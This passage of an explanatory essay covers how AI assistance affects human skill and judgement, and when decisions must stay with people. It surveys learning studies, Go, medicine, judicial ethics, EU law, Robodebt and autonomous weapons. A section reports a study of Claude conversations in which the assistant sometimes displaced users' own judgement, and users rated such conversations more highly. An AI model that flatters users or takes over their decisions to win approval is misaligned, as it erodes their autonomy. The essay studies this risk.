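| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as the programmers without AI. This is only weak evidence that AI does no harm if people ask it to explain things, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

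*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and another worked without it. Both groups then had to solve three more problems without help. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these three, compared with 74 per cent for the other group.

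The way the researchers screened people exaggerated that gap. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it, because weak solvers could get through by asking the AI. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. There, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, but again people had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

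The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a right answer, so some people may have stopped trying when they lost access to the AI. The AI users had also had less practice, since many hadn't worked out the earlier problems themselves. The result is good evidence that getting answers from AI is a poor way to practise, but it provides little evidence on whether doing so damages abilities people already have.

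Other results are mixed. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a simple game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent understood their code much less well, but they did no worse when they had to add features without the agent, apparently because it had left them with better code to start from. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers understood pieces of code equally well with and without AI, scoring 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, though such high scores left little room for a difference. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, some of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri (2026) said they had learned new skills with AI, although people aren't always good judges of what they have learned.

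Nobody has randomly assigned people to work with or without AI and followed them for years to see what they can still do. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the question is hard to settle because controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only what they produce with AI. These records can't distinguish a programmer who is learning quickly from one who is learning nothing if both hand in the same program.

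### Why Go players got better

Professional players of the board game Go improved after machines overtook them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

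This is another before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study, but it draws on decades of earlier games, so one unusual winter is less likely to explain the result. Some of the improvement may come from players memorising the openings the program plays most often. Still, there is no sign that access to a superhuman program made professionals worse.

The main difference seems to be that Go players can't use AI during a tournament game, so they still have to play well without it. AI took over much of the teaching in Go, and a player studying with it can choose a move first and then see at once how the program rates it against every alternative. A doctor who follows a mark on the screen doesn't get this feedback on their own judgement.

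Competitive programming shows a similar contrast. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to the entrants in two international competitions that ban it and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds let in people who had used AI to supplement their practice and kept out those who had used it instead of practising. The data are observational, but they suggest that an unaided test can reveal a difference between these groups that can't be seen in their everyday work.

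### How often AI displaces people's own judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. An automated tool rated whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values.

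Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and severe risks to someone's values or actions were rarer. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, sent them almost word for word, and came straight back for the next one. A few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

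Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. This is some evidence for the worry about training on approval, since users may reward an assistant for taking over their judgement. But only some users leave ratings, and a thumbs-up records how someone felt at the time. The share of risky conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although this might reflect a change in who left feedback.

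The study measured the risk of displacement in single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse. Someone who asks Claude to write one difficult message may still be able to write the next one alone. Sharma and colleagues also deny that losing a skill always leaves people with less control over their lives. Most people can't navigate by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

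### When lost skill matters

Apart from any value in using one's judgement for its own sake, losing a skill matters only if somebody will need it. Many people have become worse at mental arithmetic since they started carrying calculators, but this has done little harm because calculators are almost never wrong and a broken one is easy to replace. People still need to know which calculation to do, and it helps to notice when the answer is ten times too big.

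Skill matters more when the machine isn't always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. Suppose AI really does add 8 points, but doctors who use it become 6 points worse without it. If the AI is off for a share u of procedures, the clinic still comes out ahead as long as

8(1 − u) > 6u, or u < 57%

However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it may already have lost some skill by using it on other days. If they had lost all 6 points, the true gain over their old performance would be only 2 points, and their average performance would fall below its old level if the AI were off for more than 25 per cent of procedures.

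Automation can make a system safer even if it weakens the skills of the people who have to catch its failures. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous faults a year and its operators handle 95 per cent of them, leaving 5 accidents. Automation cuts the faults to 10, but the operators, now out of practice, handle only 70 per cent, leaving 3 accidents. Their success rate would have to fall below 50 per cent before automation made the plant less safe, assuming that the remaining faults are no more serious than the old ones.

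Other machines may also do some of the checking. The automatic check, for example, caught far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. If they do, the most important skills are those needed when all the machines fail together or when people want to take authority back. A finance ministry taking back control of its budget from AI, for example, needs more than people who can spot an odd figure.

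### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to have operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to preserve skill. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their procedures without it, far more than a practice schedule would probably require. If AI caused the fall in detection, that unaided work didn't prevent it.

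Practice might work better if it included feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. On a recorded examination where the adenomas are known, the doctor would learn of the miss at once, and no patient would be worse off. Radiologists could also get practice by writing down their own reading before they see the AI's.

Casner's study of pilots suggests practising the thinking involved in flying as well as the handling of the aircraft. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for working out what has gone wrong, instead of a fixed response to each fault.

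Changing what the AI gives people who are still learning may help. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues summarise, high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide them through the problems reduced the harm. But learners may not choose the more demanding version. Balepur's students knew that they understood less with the agent and still preferred it. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. A company that wants its junior staff to learn will probably have to test them without AI occasionally and supervise the tests.

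Mitchell and colleagues propose similar exercises for people who oversee agents, along with regular breaks and rotation between work with and without AI. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has established how much practice is enough. A hospital group could find out by randomly assigning doctors to different amounts of unaided practice and testing them on the same recordings every six months.

Bainbridge thought that operators might need the most training on the most successful automated systems, because they so rarely have to step in. Some workers will look for practice themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

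## Are there decisions that a human being must make?

Some philosophers think it matters whether a person or a machine decides a prison sentence, though a chemical plant's product is the same whichever runs the process. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that giving certain decisions to AI wrongs the person affected, even if the AI reaches the verdict that human experts would have reached. More accurate AI would not answer this objection, which isn't about mistakes.

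### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka means decisions that can change the course of someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment.

1. A judge has duties to the defendant, and a doctor to the patient, because of the roles they hold.
2. People also owe each other what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a human moral agent.
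3. When a decision touches someone's life or liberty, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That person must grasp what the decision will mean for this particular human being, endorse it as their own and communicate it.
4. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
5. An official who merely reports the system's output doesn't do it either.
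6. So when a judge or doctor hands such a decision to AI, nobody bears its weight, and the person affected misses out on the respect due to them, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka thinks citizens who hand over the decision may also stop feeling responsible for how their society treats people. Judges who have to pronounce a harsh sentence themselves may start to question whether the law behind it is just, but a system that predicts what the law requires doesn't evaluate the law.

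The third step is the hardest to establish. Suppose two defendants receive the same correct sentence, one from a judge who has studied the case and explains the decision face to face, the other in an automated letter. Many people would feel that the second defendant had been treated worse. But a human judge can also send a letter, or spend only four minutes on a case while distracted. The example supports a right to a responsible person's attention, which a human decision doesn't guarantee.

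Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics, when each of us deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the law professor Aziz Huq, discusses this complaint with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only this can be 90 per cent confident that the screen is blue now, but someone who looks at it has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been red. A court has good reason to want the second kind of evidence before punishing anyone for a past act. But officials mostly use machine learning to predict what people will do, and a judge deciding on bail also has to generalise from how other defendants behaved.

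### What judges would lose

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) make a related argument about judges. They distinguish the dignity that every human being has, which nothing can reduce, from the dignity of a role, which can grow or shrink. A stranger who spits near Cynthia's feet in the street, not knowing that she is a judge, insults her as a person but doesn't lower her standing as a judge.

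A judge's standing depends partly on giving reasons that the losing side can examine and challenge. A judge who adopts a score from a system nobody can explain has no such reasons to give, and gradually becomes an overseer of the machine's output. Tamez and Symons would let AI do a clerk's work, such as finding precedents and drafting memos, but they doubt that it could replace a respected colleague who presses a judge to reconsider.

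Fairer sentences would surely matter more than the status of judges. Tamez and Symons reply that the benefits of the current tools are too small to justify the loss, so this part of their case depends on how good the tools are. Their point about reasons is stronger, because defendants need reasons to appeal. But juries deliberate in secret and don't explain their verdicts. Tamez and Symons accept this because people trust the procedure and know who was responsible, but an AI system with a well-tested procedure and a named official in charge might meet the same standard.

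### Preferring the more accurate judge

Someone facing prison might gladly give up recognition from a human judge for a better chance of a correct verdict. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 8 of every 100 innocent defendants and an AI would wrongly imprison 3. Among 1,000 innocent defendants, insisting on human judges would send 50 more to prison, and it would be hard to justify this to them as respect for their dignity.

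Susienka accepts that some people, such as those who have suffered from biased courts, may prefer an AI judge, and wouldn't stop them from having one. People could then waive their right to a human decision. This works fairly well for patients, who bear most of the consequences of their own diagnosis. It works less well in a criminal court, because guilty defendants would choose whichever judge was more likely to acquit them by mistake.

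A court could try to offer both accuracy and recognition by having the AI propose a sentence and a judge take responsibility for it. But judges can hardly take responsibility for a sentence they have no power to reject, and if they overrule the AI as badly as people often do, the court will get more sentences wrong. Some people would accept those extra errors to have a judge who can reject the AI's proposal.

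The comparison also assumes that the human and the machine are making the same decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers, and that leaving out the rest changes the decision. A system that predicted reoffending very accurately might still leave out what prison would do to the defendant's children.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

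Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. Machines make fewer mistakes than people on many of the tasks that both can do, and people's reasoning can be just as hard to inspect. A human judge is also not always better for a person's dignity. A welfare applicant may have to describe private failings to a powerful stranger who glances at the file and takes a dislike to them, and might find a machine less humiliating.

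Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet industry performance standards, and comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality. But Huq wouldn't use machines for decisions with a moral component, which excludes much of what happens in civil and criminal trials. Huq and Susienka therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree most clearly about bail, which Huq treats as a prediction, though it also determines whether someone loses their liberty.

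Courts and regulators would still have to define "well-calibrated". Suppose a tool marks people as likely to reoffend. In both of the groups below, it marks 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it marks do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Marked high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Marked high-risk but won't reoffend | 200 | 80 |
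| Chance of a wrong mark for someone who won't reoffend | 40% (200/500) | 10% (80/800) |

The tool treats the groups equally by two measures of fairness and very unequally by a third. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise all the common measures at once. There is a similar dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics point out that it wrongly marks Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, but its owner rejects many of the criticisms. Choosing which measure to equalise is a moral decision, and somebody has to make it even if machines then decide every case.

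Huq also doubts that letting individuals appeal to a human will always reduce mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 grades wrong, and human reviewers correct 10 of them on appeal but also raise 20 grades that were right. That leaves 60 wrong grades, and the new mistakes favour families who know how to complain.

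Checking the whole system would avoid this, but it might come too late for someone who needs help now. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Even a very accurate system will sometimes make such mistakes, so people need a way to correct them individually as well as a right to a good system.

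### Who answers for a mistake

If a hospital's AI wrongly denies someone a kidney, nobody can usefully punish the AI. Responsibility could fall on the company that built it, the managers who bought it or the doctor who approved its answer. The doctor is the easiest to blame because the doctor's name is on the form.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the institutions behind it.

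*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies that produced the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief said facial recognition hadn't failed and blamed a sloppy investigation, for which a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the police leadership had chosen to use an unreliable system.

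How much blame the approver deserves depends on what they knew and what they could do. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes operators who don't look at evidence against the machine from those who see it and follow the machine anyway. The first group may be negligent, while the second give up their own judgement when they have a duty to use it. Neither description fits someone with an impossible workload. If an official has 20 seconds for each file and misses a contradiction on page 12, it is reasonable to blame the manager who set the pace but not the official.

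The same principle applies when an organisation forbids overrides, as Himmelreich thinks it sometimes should. A hospital that tells its doctors to follow the AI should take responsibility for the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn against giving overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They recommend several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one report, while developers check whether performance is declining across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can demand that the developers retrain the system.

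Clear lines of responsibility would ensure that somebody pays compensation and fixes the fault, but they wouldn't satisfy Susienka, who also wants somebody to take responsibility for decisions that were right.

### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that there is no guidance on how to judge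 the quality of the human review.

Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if any human involvement exempted a decision from it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but wouldn't reveal how it had weighed the facts about her. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

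The court disagreed. It held, the National Law Review reports, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, applicants would have a gap in their legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

The court considered how much the score determines the decision in practice, even when a bank employee has the formal authority to decide. However, it did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score before a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores seems to be covered by the ruling, while one that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview may not be.

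Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't generally require a person to make the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness of a bias is often not enough to overcome it.

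These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July to postpone them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

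### When human oversight protects a bad system

Green thinks rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies require, which fits much of the evidence on human checks. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected.

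Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. His argument seems hasty, because a score can influence a decision without determining it. But he is right that a warning to use the score carefully doesn't make the score any better.

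Even perfect oversight wouldn't help if a system's purpose were unjust. If a police force used facial recognition to track peaceful protesters, officers who caught every false match would make the tracking more accurate and therefore more harmful.

Green would make institutions justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and test whether people can oversee it as planned. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, the algorithm's proper role would depend on how far it can be trusted and how much discretion the decision calls for, as the table shows.

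| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy enough | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People alone |
| Algorithm trustworthy enough | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need similar approval from the city council before they can use surveillance technology.

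Green's plan would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. But the public can also misjudge one. Huq notes that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer. Under Green's plan, algorithms would also have to meet a higher standard than the officials they would replace, who rarely have to prove that their own judgement works. It would be fairer to publish the error rates of both.

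### Robodebt

An institutional check might have prevented great harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records, and if the two didn't match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The calculation would spread the earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, show A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person had none, and produce a debt. People had to disprove such debts themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

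In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and blamed ministers and senior officials. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Robodebt's calculation was simple arithmetic, and an official who followed the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debts. The case therefore doesn't prove that a person must make such decisions, although it is often cited as proof. A human approver would have helped only if they had the time and authority to reject averaged income as evidence. Under Green's plan, the department would have had to defend the averaging in public before sending any letters, and a single example like the one above might have been enough to stop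 the scheme.

The scheme doesn't test Susienka's claim, because so many of its decisions were wrong. Tax offices send correct automated bills all the time, and few people feel this violates their dignity. People in debt seem to most need a correct calculation and an official who can fix mistakes quickly.

### Lethal force

A government can't undo a killing the way it can repay money it has wrongly taken. Many people who would happily let a machine calculate benefits think it should never choose whom to kill. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated it.

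Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines can't make moral judgements, and so can't kill for the right reasons. The obvious reply is that a civilian would rather survive a battle against machines than die through the mistake of a soldier with good reasons. Susienka treats weapons as a separate case, since soldiers often have only seconds to act and don't have the relationship with their targets that a doctor has with a patient or a judge with a defendant.

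A human in the loop has not always prevented terrible mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three airmen. The crews had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong, but they still followed its classification of the aircraft as threats. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite evidence that Israeli analysts using Lavender, an AI system that listed potential targets in Gaza, sometimes spent only a few seconds on each before approving it. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

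It might still be worth having people approve decisions because they slow things down. Huq suggests that if a human role led to fewer drone strikes without seriously harming the war effort, there might be a duty to keep it. Suppose strikes approved by people kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, and autonomous strikes kill 0.2. If autonomy also leads an army to carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 40 to 60, even though each strike kills fewer civilians on average.

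In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the question into public view. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

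Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not argue that only a person may decide to kill, so his objection would no longer hold if tests showed that AI had become reliable enough. Someone who shares Susienka's view of life-and-death decisions could still object to a perfectly reliable weapon.

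The Pentagon objected to a contractor deciding how the military may use what it buys. The objection is serious because voters can't remove a company's executives. But a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and its refusal doesn't stop the government from setting its own policy or finding another supplier.

The Pentagon's existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each target. OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute, listed "human responsibility for the use of force" among its principles. A commander can be responsible for launching a weapon without choosing whom it kills. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence against missiles in an empty stretch of sea has in effect already chosen the targets. But if a commander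 sends a drone to search a town for fighters, the drone has to judge which people there are fighters, and no human has decided that any particular one of them should die.
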